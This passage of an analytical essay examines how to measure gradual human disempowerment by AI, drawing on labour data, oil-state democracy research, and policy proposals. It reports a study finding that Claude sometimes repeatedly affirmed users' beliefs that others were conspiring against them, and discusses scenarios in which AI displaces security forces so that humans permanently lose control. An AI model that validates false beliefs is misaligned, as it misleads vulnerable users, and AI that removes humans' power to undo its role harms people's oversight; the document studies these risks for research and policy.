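| Culture | The share of widely consumed content that people mainly create; how common and how deep relationships with AI are; changes in how culture spreads; tests of AI's ability to persuade people and affect their emotions |
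| State | The complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can understand it; AI's role in legal processes, policy-making and security forces; whether democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes |

They also want to track how a change in one area affects the others, for instance through AI's role in lobbying. A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, was set up to gather such indicators.

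Few of the metrics are ready to use. National accounts don't report AI's income separately, and a tax reform unrelated to AI can make laws more complex. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often have no outside reference point for judging how well an institution serves people.

### When using AI doesn't mean losing influence

Several of these metrics rise whenever people use AI more, even if they lose nothing by it. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, objects that someone who has AI write all their code isn't necessarily disempowered. A programmer who used to finish one product a year and now finishes five has more influence. Another who also delegates everything may no longer understand the code and may approve whatever the AI proposes. Usage data would show AI writing 100% of the code in both cases. Kulveit and colleagues list the difference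 between helpful augmentation and harmful displacement as an open research question.

The post suggests looking for other signs of disempowerment, such as whether people can predict what a system will do. Controlling a system gives people little power if they don't know what effects their choices will have. Researchers could also ask people whether they feel disempowered, or test whether they are approving AI's decisions without checking them by planting errors that a careful reviewer should catch.

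### Three candidate measures

For any proposed measure, it helps to ask what it records, what else could change it and what could serve as a comparison. The table lists the answers for two measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose in some form, and for a third based on their argument about taxes.

| Measure | What it records | What else moves it | Possible comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of organisational decisions without human review | Decisions that take effect before anyone checks them | Older automation; the definition of a decision | Branches of one organisation that introduce AI at different dates |
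| Labour's share of income | Pay for work as a share of all income | Commodity prices; the mix of industries; where firms report profits | The same industry in countries where AI spreads at different speeds |
| Share of public revenue from taxes on work | Income tax on wages, plus payroll taxes | Tax rates; ageing; booms in profits | Regions with the same tax law but different exposure to AI |

The share of decisions made without human review depends on whether researchers count every decision equally or weight each by its value. Suppose a bank's software approves a million card payments a day while its staff approve 1,000 business loans. About 99.9% of the decisions are already made without review, so handing every loan to AI would raise the share by only 0.1 points. If the payments are worth $50 million and the loans $200 million, weighting by value would show a rise from 20% to 100%. But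 many important decisions, such as whom to dismiss, have no obvious monetary value.

Official review may also mean little in practice. Planted errors offer a way to adjust for this:

effective review = share of decisions that people review × share of planted errors they catch

A firm that reviews 90% of decisions but catches 20% of planted errors scores 18%, while one that reviews half and catches 80% scores 40%. Testers would need to run the same test before a firm adopts AI, because managers also approve their colleagues' decisions without checking them properly. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that testers tend to plant the kinds of error they expect, and that an organisation may not act on the errors its staff catch, for instance because it fears liability.

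Labour's share of income is much easier to obtain. Kulveit and colleagues say it has been around 60% of US GDP for over a century. A fall would fit their idea of relative disempowerment even if pay were rising. If AI raised national income from 100 to 200 and total pay from 60 to 80, workers would earn a third more, but their share would fall from 60% to 40%.

Labour's share of income can also fall when AI has replaced nobody. In a hypothetical economy, law firms earn 50 and pay 40 of it in wages, while energy companies earn 50 and pay 20. If energy prices rise by half and wages stay the same, total income rises from 100 to 125 and labour's share falls from 60% to 48%. Comparing the same industry across countries would remove much of this problem, but a multinational can move its reported profits to another country without changing who does the work. The measure could also miss a real loss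 of influence. Chief executives' salaries count as labour income, so if they rose enough, the share could stay at 60% while most people's earnings fell.

The share of revenue from taxes on work is the closest measure of how much a government depends on its citizens. Suppose a government gets 50% of its revenue from taxes on wages, 30% from taxes on sales and 20% from taxes on company profits. If AI triples the revenue from profits, the share from work falls to 36%, although workers pay as much as before. A cut in income tax would also lower the share. Researchers could separate the two causes by applying one year's tax rates to the wages, sales and profits of every later year. They would also have to decide how to treat sales taxes, which depend on people having money to spend.

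A policy meant to protect people could also lower this share. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue to support people's incomes and subsidise human participation, but they also warn that a state that hands out wealth from AI gains power over its citizens and needs them less. How alarming a falling share is therefore depends on whether governments serve their citizens less when they rely less on taxing them.

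### Governments that live on oil

Oil-rich states provide the closest observational test. Political scientists call a government a "rentier state" if it gets much of its money from abroad, typically by selling oil, instead of from its own citizens. Such a government can keep taxes low and spend heavily on its supporters, so people may have less reason to demand a say in government.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored democracy from 0 to 10 and measured reliance on oil by fuel exports as a share of GDP. His regression controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD group of mostly rich countries, and the country's democracy score five years earlier. A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, at about 45% of GDP, would lose 1.5 points on the democracy score. Exports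 of other minerals had a similar effect, but food exports did not. This fits the theory, since the money from crops goes mostly to private producers, who employ many people.

Ross also examined whether taxes explain the oil effect. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits, goods and services were more democratic, and including this share in the regression reduced the oil effect by 17%. But the link with taxes faded when he allowed two or three years for it to appear, and he called the evidence on mechanisms suggestive. His tax measure also includes taxes on company profits, so a government funded by taxes on AI companies would look as dependent on taxpayers as one funded by taxes on wages.

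The main weakness is that the result comes largely from comparing different countries, and Saudi Arabia differs from Portugal in many ways besides oil. In a footnote, Ross reports that oil was no longer significant when he used fixed effects. This may mean that lasting differences between countries produced the result, or that 27 years was too short to detect changes within countries.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, studied this problem with much longer historical data, covering 1800 to 2006. They argued that reliance on oil is itself a product of a country's history. For example, a badly governed country may develop few other industries, so that oil makes up most of its economy. Using fixed effects for countries and years, they found no sign that oil harmed democracy. They also followed 53 resource-reliant countries individually and found only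 eight where democracy seemed to decline as resource wealth rose.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and objected to this use of each country's own past. Many oil states became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries did so much faster. They also argued that the effect should appear only once governments controlled the oil profits. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries, but then many governments seized the companies' assets or renegotiated their contracts. By one estimate the paper cites, these seizures raised governments' share of the profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

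Their figures for the annual chance of a transition to democracy allow a simple difference-in-differences comparison. Oil producers here are countries with more than $100 of oil income per person.

| | 1940–1980 | 1981–2002 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil producers | 1.74% | 1.56% | −0.18 |
| Other countries | 1.67% | 3.70% | +2.03 |

The estimate is −0.18 − 2.03 = −2.21 percentage points a year. With a threshold of $500 per person, it is −3.01 points. The two groups had almost the same rate before 1980, which is reassuring.

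However, nearly all of the gap arose because other countries became more democratic. The parallel trends assumption therefore requires that oil producers would have democratised along with them had their governments not controlled the oil money. Democratisation was strong in eastern Europe, where the collapse of Soviet power removed an obstacle that most oil states had never faced. Andersen and Ross controlled for the spread of democracy within each region and worldwide, and still found that oil had a negative effect on democracy after the early 1980s.

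The estimated effect depends on which year is treated as the turning point. On a democracy scale from 0 to 100, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers the score by about 1 point over five years if the turning point is 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is 1984. According to the paper, the lack of reliable data on nationalisation makes it impossible to prove that government control of oil was the cause.

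The dispute is now about where the effect exists. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that any harm to democracy is largely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Since the early 1980s, Latin American oil producers have become democratic, while the record in Africa and Southeast Asia is mixed. They also find that very few studies convincingly separate the effect of oil from other causes. Ross's original results had already suggested the regional pattern, since adding an indicator for the Arabian Peninsula shrank the oil effect by about 60%. In his later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), Ross claims more narrowly that oil helps authoritarian governments last longer.

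### How far oil resembles AI

The oil evidence gives some support to the idea that a government with its own source of money can more easily resist demands for democracy, but much weaker support to the idea that established democracies would stop answering to their citizens. In Ross's 2001 model, a discovery worth $10 billion a year in a country of 20 million people lowers the democracy score by 0.93 points if average income is $800, but by only 0.16 if it is $8,000. He notes that large discoveries had no discernible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the US. The countries that have adopted AI fastest are also mostly rich.

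It also matters who receives the profits. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the oil money, and oil producers became democracies about as often as other countries. Profits from AI likewise go first to companies, which may be based abroad. If AI replaced workers, a government that couldn't tax those profits could become poorer while still depending on its citizens' work for revenue.

In other respects AI could have a larger effect than oil. Oil money pays for police and soldiers but doesn't replace them, so even a rich ruler needs people who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could do much of the work of the security forces, removing the chance that officers refuse to fire on a crowd.

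Democracy scores also capture only part of how well a government serves people. They cover how leaders gain power and what limits those leaders face. A ruler can ignore public opinion and still pay for good hospitals, so a full test would also need data on public services and on whether policy follows what citizens want.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

The effect on individuals is easier to observe. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from the consumer version of Claude, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. Under the study's definition, people are situationally disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't truly their own, or act against their own values.

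The researchers give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI model might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure them to rank economic needs above nature when that isn't what they really believe. Or it might write a public comment for them that misstates their position.

A transcript rarely reveals someone's deeper values, so the study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common severe rating was for the potential to distort beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In a typical case, Claude repeatedly confirmed a user's belief that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were conspiring against them.

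This measure separates delegation from loss of influence, which a count of AI use can't do. Software development made up about 40% of conversations, but fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so a sailor with satellite navigation isn't disempowered by forgetting how to steer by the stars. Deferring to an AI model doesn't count either, unless it distorts the person's beliefs, values or actions.

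Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written. They found actions based on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and actions that users seemed to regret in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

With events this rare, however, a few false alarms could make the figures too high. If the model wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, that alone would give a rate of 0.05%. In the validation test, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this measure treats "moderate" and "severe" as matching. It would be more useful for people to read a large sample of the flagged conversations, with the users' consent, and report how many were flagged by mistake.

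The study also found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. This result comes from conversations that users chose to submit with feedback, and Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any particular model. A change in what people discuss could produce it, even if Claude behaved the same way on each topic. For example, if 8% of personal conversations and 1% of all others had moderate or severe potential, an increase in personal conversations from 10% to 20% of the total would raise the overall rate from 1.7% to 2.4%.

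Comparing conversations on the same topic before and after a new model's release would remove this effect. Giving the new model to randomly chosen users first would be better still. Neither comparison would show what people would have believed or done without any AI, and some would have gotten equally bad advice from a friend.

Asking users how they feel may not solve the problem of measuring disempowerment. They gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They may enjoy agreement that harms them later, or some may want to hand over decisions.

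Sharma and colleagues suggest how these individual effects could add up to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. People who work with AI may outcompete people who work alone, even if what they produce reflects their values less well. More of the economy's output would then drift away from what people want, even though people still held the jobs. Payroll data would not show this, and neither would a study of consumer conversations unless it also tracked what people produced at work.

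## Whether a warning could come before the change is irreversible

A measure of human influence works as a warning only if it changes while people can still do something about it:

time to a warning + time to respond < time until the change is irreversible

If researchers need six years to establish that people are losing influence, and a government needs two more to act, the loss has to stay reversible for more than eight years for the warning to come in time. Four years of research on jobs give a fair idea of how long a warning takes, and recent laws give some idea of how long a response takes. The time until the change becomes irreversible is much harder to estimate.

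### From ChatGPT to the first evidence

A warning can come only after firms have adopted AI and changed something because of it, such as how many people they hire. Someone has to release data covering the change, with enough observations to distinguish it from chance. Researchers then have to determine whether AI was the cause. These stages overlap, so the total delay is shorter than the sum of their lengths.

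| Date | Event | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 0 |
| January 2023 | The business version of Copilot goes on sale | 2 |
| October 2023 | Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs starts to fall year on year in the ADP data | 11 |
| June 2025 | The Copilot study's data end | 31 |
| August 2025 | The first ADP paper appears | 33 |
| November 2026 | The Copilot study appears | 48 |

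The October 2023 date comes from ADP Research, the payroll company's research arm, which tracks these figures with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. By June 2026, employment in these jobs had been lower than a year earlier for 33 months in a row. The June figures were out by 22 July, so the data now come out within weeks. Firms can also respond quickly. In the Copilot study, hiring began to fall about five months after a contract review.

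Most of the delay came from gathering observations and ruling out other causes. The Copilot study appeared 46 months after the product went on sale. Its data cover the first 29 months, and faster payroll data would not have shortened the 17 months between the end of the data and publication. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published about a month after their last data, but they made no firm causal claim. Sixteen months later, economists are still arguing about whether interest rates, remote work or education explain the findings.

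The delay is shorter if measured from when AI probably began to reduce hiring. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab accepts that the declines before 2024 probably had other causes. On that view, the first paper came 8 to 19 months after the effect began. A public dashboard could have prompted a warning in late 2023, but AI probably hadn't caused the declines it would have shown.

Governments need time to respond as well. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports that a California law signed in September 2026 will require employers to give notice when AI is responsible for mass layoffs. The law only requires disclosure, and it takes effect in July 2027, ten months after it was signed. Adding those ten months to the 48 between ChatGPT's release and the Copilot study gives nearly five years.

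A loss of influence would probably take longer to establish than a loss of jobs. Payroll records count millions of people every month, while a country that votes every four years holds only five national elections in two decades. Researchers would also have to agree on how to measure influence.

### Costly to undo, or beyond anyone's power to undo

If a tax office replaced its 500 inspectors with AI, it could probably rehire most of them a year later. After ten years, many would have retired, and the office would have to train new inspectors with few experienced ones left to teach them. Undoing the change would then be expensive, but still possible if the government chose to pay for it.

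The change is irreversible in a stronger sense if nobody who wants to undo it has the power to. Suppose the company that runs the tax office's AI also provides most of the government's revenue and controls the systems its courts and police depend on. Ministers could order the company out but might be unable to enforce the order.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the stronger sense. It defines permanent disempowerment as humanity permanently losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to regain it. Delegating work to AI does not meet this definition if people keep effective decision rights, can replace the AI and have institutions that can revise the arrangement.

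Those conditions suggest checks that governments could make in advance. The tax office could work without AI for a week each year and record how many cases it completes. If that number fell from 80% of normal output to 10% over several years, officials would know that the change was becoming harder to undo, even if the office's work with AI was the best it had ever been.

Observational data can't show that a change is permanent. In 1960, someone studying Spain would have seen 21 years of dictatorship with little sign of an end, but Spaniards voted freely again in 1977. A study can show only that people have not regained influence so far, or that they have lost a particular means of regaining it.

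### How fast it could happen

Some evidence indicates how quickly a change can become hard to undo. The share of surveyed Danish firms using AI nearly tripled in two years, and employers can stop recruiting within months. Rebuilding experience takes longer. If an industry stopped hiring beginners in 2024 and resumed in 2030, in 2034 it would have hardly anyone with four to ten years' experience. Firms could not fill that gap by recruiting from competitors, because their competitors would have it too.

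A government's source of money can also change fast. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments of oil-producing developing countries took over nearly all the profits from their oil within about fifteen years. Any effect on democracy took longer to become visible.

There is no comparable historical evidence on how fast people could lose the power to undo a change. Every past ruler needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate, so Spain's recovery is weak evidence about a state in which AI does those jobs. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating such scenarios as established forecasts, since many depend on capabilities nobody has yet demonstrated or on social conditions that may never arise. Payroll data can't settle whether the change would take five years or fifty.

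### Could the methods miss it altogether?

A warning might also never come. A worldwide change leaves no country untouched, and difference-in-differences cancels whatever loss of influence all countries share.

If the gap between countries that adopt AI quickly and those that adopt it slowly keeps growing as their use of AI diverges, that is still a reason to worry, even though the gap doesn't reveal the total loss. The gap could mislead if companies move from slow adopters to fast ones and take their tax payments with them. Slow adopters might then lose more influence over companies than fast adopters do, which would make AI appear to protect people.

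Natural experiments such as contract reviews will also keep arising after every firm has some form of AI, but each would measure the effect of only one new product. If five successive products each reduced junior hiring by 5%, and no product's effect depended on the earlier ones, the total reduction would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

Outages are particularly useful for studying irreversibility because they show how well people cope without AI. If an outage stopped 5% of an insurer's work in 2026 and a similar one stopped 40% in 2030, the insurer would have become much more dependent on AI. Researchers could learn this while the insurer could still reverse the change.

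Changes that appear only past a threshold are harder to warn about. A strike at a power company works as long as the company can't run without the strikers. As the share of essential tasks that AI can do rises from 50% to 90%, a strike still cuts off the electricity, so a study of past strikes would find that workers had lost no power. Once AI can do all the essential tasks, a strike achieves nothing, and no analysis of earlier strikes could have shown how close that point was.

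Researchers could instead study the share of essential tasks that only people can do, which here is the link that leads to the threshold. This share falls from 50% to 30% and then 10%, so it gives a warning before strikes stop working. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step in such a pathway needs its own evidence. Economists could test, for example, whether pay settlements become less generous after an employer automates essential work. Engineers would still have to judge which tasks are essential, and the threshold might not be where they expect.

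Pay could also rise while influence falls, and an alarm based on wages and jobs would not go off. Researchers would need to track other outcomes, such as whether laws change when public opinion does or whether officials catch errors planted in AI's proposals. They would have to start recording some of these soon. ADP's researchers could reconstruct employment in 2022 because employers had kept payroll records, but nobody can now test how carefully officials checked proposals that year.

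### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a new technology is easy to change early on, when nobody can reliably predict its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Copilot followed this pattern on a small scale. In January 2023 a company could easily turn it down, but had no evidence of its effect on hiring. By the time that evidence came out in November 2026, most of the large firms in the study had already bought Copilot.

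Collingridge's advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. For the tax office, that might mean keeping a small group of inspectors who handle some cases without AI. They would cost money every year, but they could train others if the office needed to return to working without AI.

### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a more formal argument for caution when a decision is irreversible, using the development of natural areas as their example. People who preserve a valley can still build on it later, but if they build on it and then learn that it was more valuable than they thought, they can't restore it. Waiting therefore has a value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. The OECD describes this "quasi-option value" as the value of the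 information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to hand a public service over to AI permanently. There is an 80% chance that this would bring a net gain of 30 and a 20% chance of a net loss of 100. The expected value of going ahead now is

0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 = +4

A government that ignored the possibility of learning more would go ahead. Now suppose that a one-year delay costs 5 in lost savings but reveals whether the change would be harmful. The government would then go ahead only if it was harmless, so waiting is worth

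0.8 × (30 − 5) = 20

This is 16 more than going ahead at once, even for a government that is not averse to risk. But the advantage shrinks the longer the answer takes. If each further year also loses 5, a four-year delay reduces the value of waiting to 0.8 × (30 − 20) = 8, and a five-year delay reduces it to 4, the same as going ahead at once. In this example, it would still be worth waiting for a study that took as long as the Copilot one, but not for one that took six years.

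The argument does not always favour restricting a technology. It applies only when the technology's effects are uncertain and could be irreversible, and when there is a chance to learn more about them. People learn little by waiting if nobody collects data in the meantime. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. For instance, if a ban on medical AI delays a treatment, some patients may die before the government lifts the ban.

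The same reasoning applies to firms. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) relates it to Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's work on investment, which also finds value in keeping options open when an investment can't be undone. But a firm considers its own costs, and if closing its training scheme makes experienced workers scarce throughout the industry, most of that cost falls on other employers and on people looking for a first job.

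### Deciding when to act

A government can mistakenly act against a harm that was never coming, at cost C, or fail to act against one that was coming, at loss L. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* describes both risks in US job policy, where overreacting could waste resources and underpreparing could leave workers without support.

If the probability of harm is p, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × L. Acting is the better choice when

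p > C ÷ (C + L)

If missing the harm is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, then C = 1 and L = 50, and the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. The formula assumes that acting always prevents the harm. If acting works only one time in five, L falls to 50 × 0.2 = 10, and the threshold rises to 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%.

This rule needs the probability of harm, which a significance test doesn't provide. A p-value is calculated on the assumption that there is no effect, so finding the probability of harm also requires an estimate of how likely the harm was before the study. The table applies Bayes' rule to a study that detects a real harm 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no harm.

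| Probability of harm before the study | After a significant result | After a non-significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 64% | 2.3% |

If the threshold for acting is a 2% probability of harm, someone who starts at 1% should act only if the study finds an effect, while someone who starts at 10% should act either way. Both calculations assume that the study tests the harm itself. A study of junior hiring tests at most the first step towards a loss of influence, so it should change the probability much less.

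One way to get a starting figure is to estimate the probability of each step and multiply. If there is a 40% chance that AI replaces most human work, a 50% chance that institutions would then depend much less on people, and a 10% chance that this would lead to a permanent loss of influence, the overall probability is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 2%. Doubling any of these figures doubles the result. Only the first is close to anything labour economists measure.

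Nobody has measured L either, and the rule depends heavily on it. The table shows the threshold for three invented policies under different assumptions about L.

| Policy | L = 5 | L = 50 | L = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency training programme, C = 1 | 17% | 2% | 0.02% |
| Limits on AI in government, C = 5 | 50% | 9% | 0.1% |
| Ban on many commercial uses, C = 20 | 80% | 29% | 0.4% |

A large enough L would justify almost any policy, including contradictory ones. Supporters of a ban could say that AI might permanently disempower humanity, and opponents could say that a ban might let a hostile dictatorship dominate the world. Both losses would be enormous, and neither has a reliable probability. If both sides use the rule this way, it can't help them choose a policy.

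The rule is more useful for comparing policies. Low-cost, reversible policies can make sense across a wide range of values for L, while a ban requires much more confidence. But low cost alone doesn't justify a policy, because one that costs a hundredth as much and prevents the harm a hundredth as often has the same threshold. A reporting law prevents little directly, so its main value is the information it provides for later decisions.

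### The Canaries Dashboard

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP already run a monthly monitor, the Canaries Dashboard, which covers more than 730 occupations and was last updated on 21 October 2026. At launch, its sample was 25,000 firms that in November 2022 had employed 4.6 million workers with a known occupation. The Lab states that the dashboard measures a correlation between AI exposure and employment, not a causal effect.

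Its figures for men and women show why a single indicator can mislead. The table gives the annual percentage growth in employment for workers aged 22 to 25.

| Group and period | Most exposed fifth | Least exposed fifth | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, since November 2022 | −4.5 | +1.3 | −5.8 |
| Women, past year | −5.4 | −3.6 | −1.8 |
| Men, since November 2022 | −2.5 | +2.7 | −5.2 |
| Men, past year | −3.1 | +1.1 | −4.2 |

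For young women, the gap between exposed and the least exposed jobs was much smaller in the past year than on average since 2022. A warning based on the gap would have weakened, even though employment in exposed jobs was falling faster than before. The gap narrowed because employment in the least exposed jobs had also begun to fall. That fall may have had nothing to do with AI, but a monitor needs to report employment levels as well as the gap for people to notice it.

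If its rule for including firms stays the same, the dashboard will also lose its pre-ChatGPT employment baseline by the end of 2027. It includes only firms with five years of continuous data, and that five-year window moves forward each month. The window that ended in April 2026 began in May 2021, only 18 months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Lab plans to expand and reweight the sample, and could fix the problem then.

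The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Transformation Tracker follows broader signs that AI is producing explosive economic growth. The Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that seven of the tracker's 12 indicators showed no evidence of such growth in May 2026, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of those two is capital's share of income, which matters for disempowerment because it rises when labour's share falls. But the Lab describes the increase as the continuation of a long-running trend. Because that trend began long before generative AI, the increase is weak evidence of a change caused by AI, despite the tracker's strong rating.

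### Laws that make employers report

US lawmakers want employers to report AI's effects directly. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) on 5 November. House members introduced their own version in June 2026, and Giella still listed the proposal among bills in Congress on 3 December.

According to the law firm Jackson Lewis (2025), the bill would initially cover public companies and federal agencies. They would report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained substantially due to AI, and how many vacant positions they had decided not to refill. Counting unfilled positions is sensible because most studies that find fewer junior jobs attribute the decline to reduced hiring.

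Under the bill, employers would have 30 days after each quarter to report, and the Labor Department would have to publish the data within 60 days of the quarter's end. A layoff would appear in public data two to five months after it happened. That is quick, but releasing the data was already one of the shorter delays. The bill would do less to establish whether AI caused a layoff, because each employer would have to judge what it would have done without AI. GovAI questions whether anyone can attribute layoffs to AI reliably.

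New York's experience gives some reason for doubt. The state has asked employers since 2025 whether AI contributed to mass layoffs, and Giella reports that no notice filed in the following year cited it. Yet in a nationwide count by the firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas, AI was the stated reason for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total. The two sources cover different layoffs, so both could be accurate. But employers may also be more willing to mention AI to investors than on a government form.

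Other proposals would collect different information. The table draws on Giella, Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026), the CHRO Association (a group for human resources chiefs), and the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

| Measure | What it would add | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
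| AI Workforce PREPARE Act (federal) | Questions about AI in federal surveys; disclosure of AI's role in mass layoffs | Senate subcommittee hearing, July 2026 |
| AWARE Act (federal) | Official data on AI's effects on hiring, vacancies, pay and hours | Approved 19–14 by a House committee, June 2026 |
| California SB 951 | Layoff notices that mention AI; quarterly state summaries | Signed; in force from July 2027 |
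| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Layoff notices that address AI's role | In force since October 2026 |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Annual reports from public companies and businesses with more than 50 employees | Passed by the legislature; awaiting the governor's signature in late August 2026 |

The New York bill comes closest to measuring influence as well as jobs, because employers would have to describe how people oversee their AI systems. These descriptions could be vague, but they would be a starting point for checking how many decisions people actually review.

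Better links between existing records might help more than asking employers to name a cause. At the Senate hearing, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, proposed linking firms' survey answers about AI to their actual hiring and wages. She also wanted employers to add occupations to the wage records they already submit. Researchers could then compare junior programmers at firms that use AI with those at firms that don't, much as they can in Denmark. They would still have to account for other differences between the two groups, since firms choose whether to adopt AI. But they could start years earlier than if they had to negotiate access to private data.

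How soon a warning could come also depends on when these measures begin. If the AWARE Act passed, the Bureau of Labor Statistics would have up to 18 months to start collecting data, and information about earlier years would be limited to what people remembered or had already recorded. Governments could respond faster by deciding in advance what a warning would trigger. In the US, extended unemployment benefits already start automatically when a state's unemployment reaches a set level. A similar rule for young workers could release training money after a sustained fall in hiring, without waiting for economists to agree on the cause.
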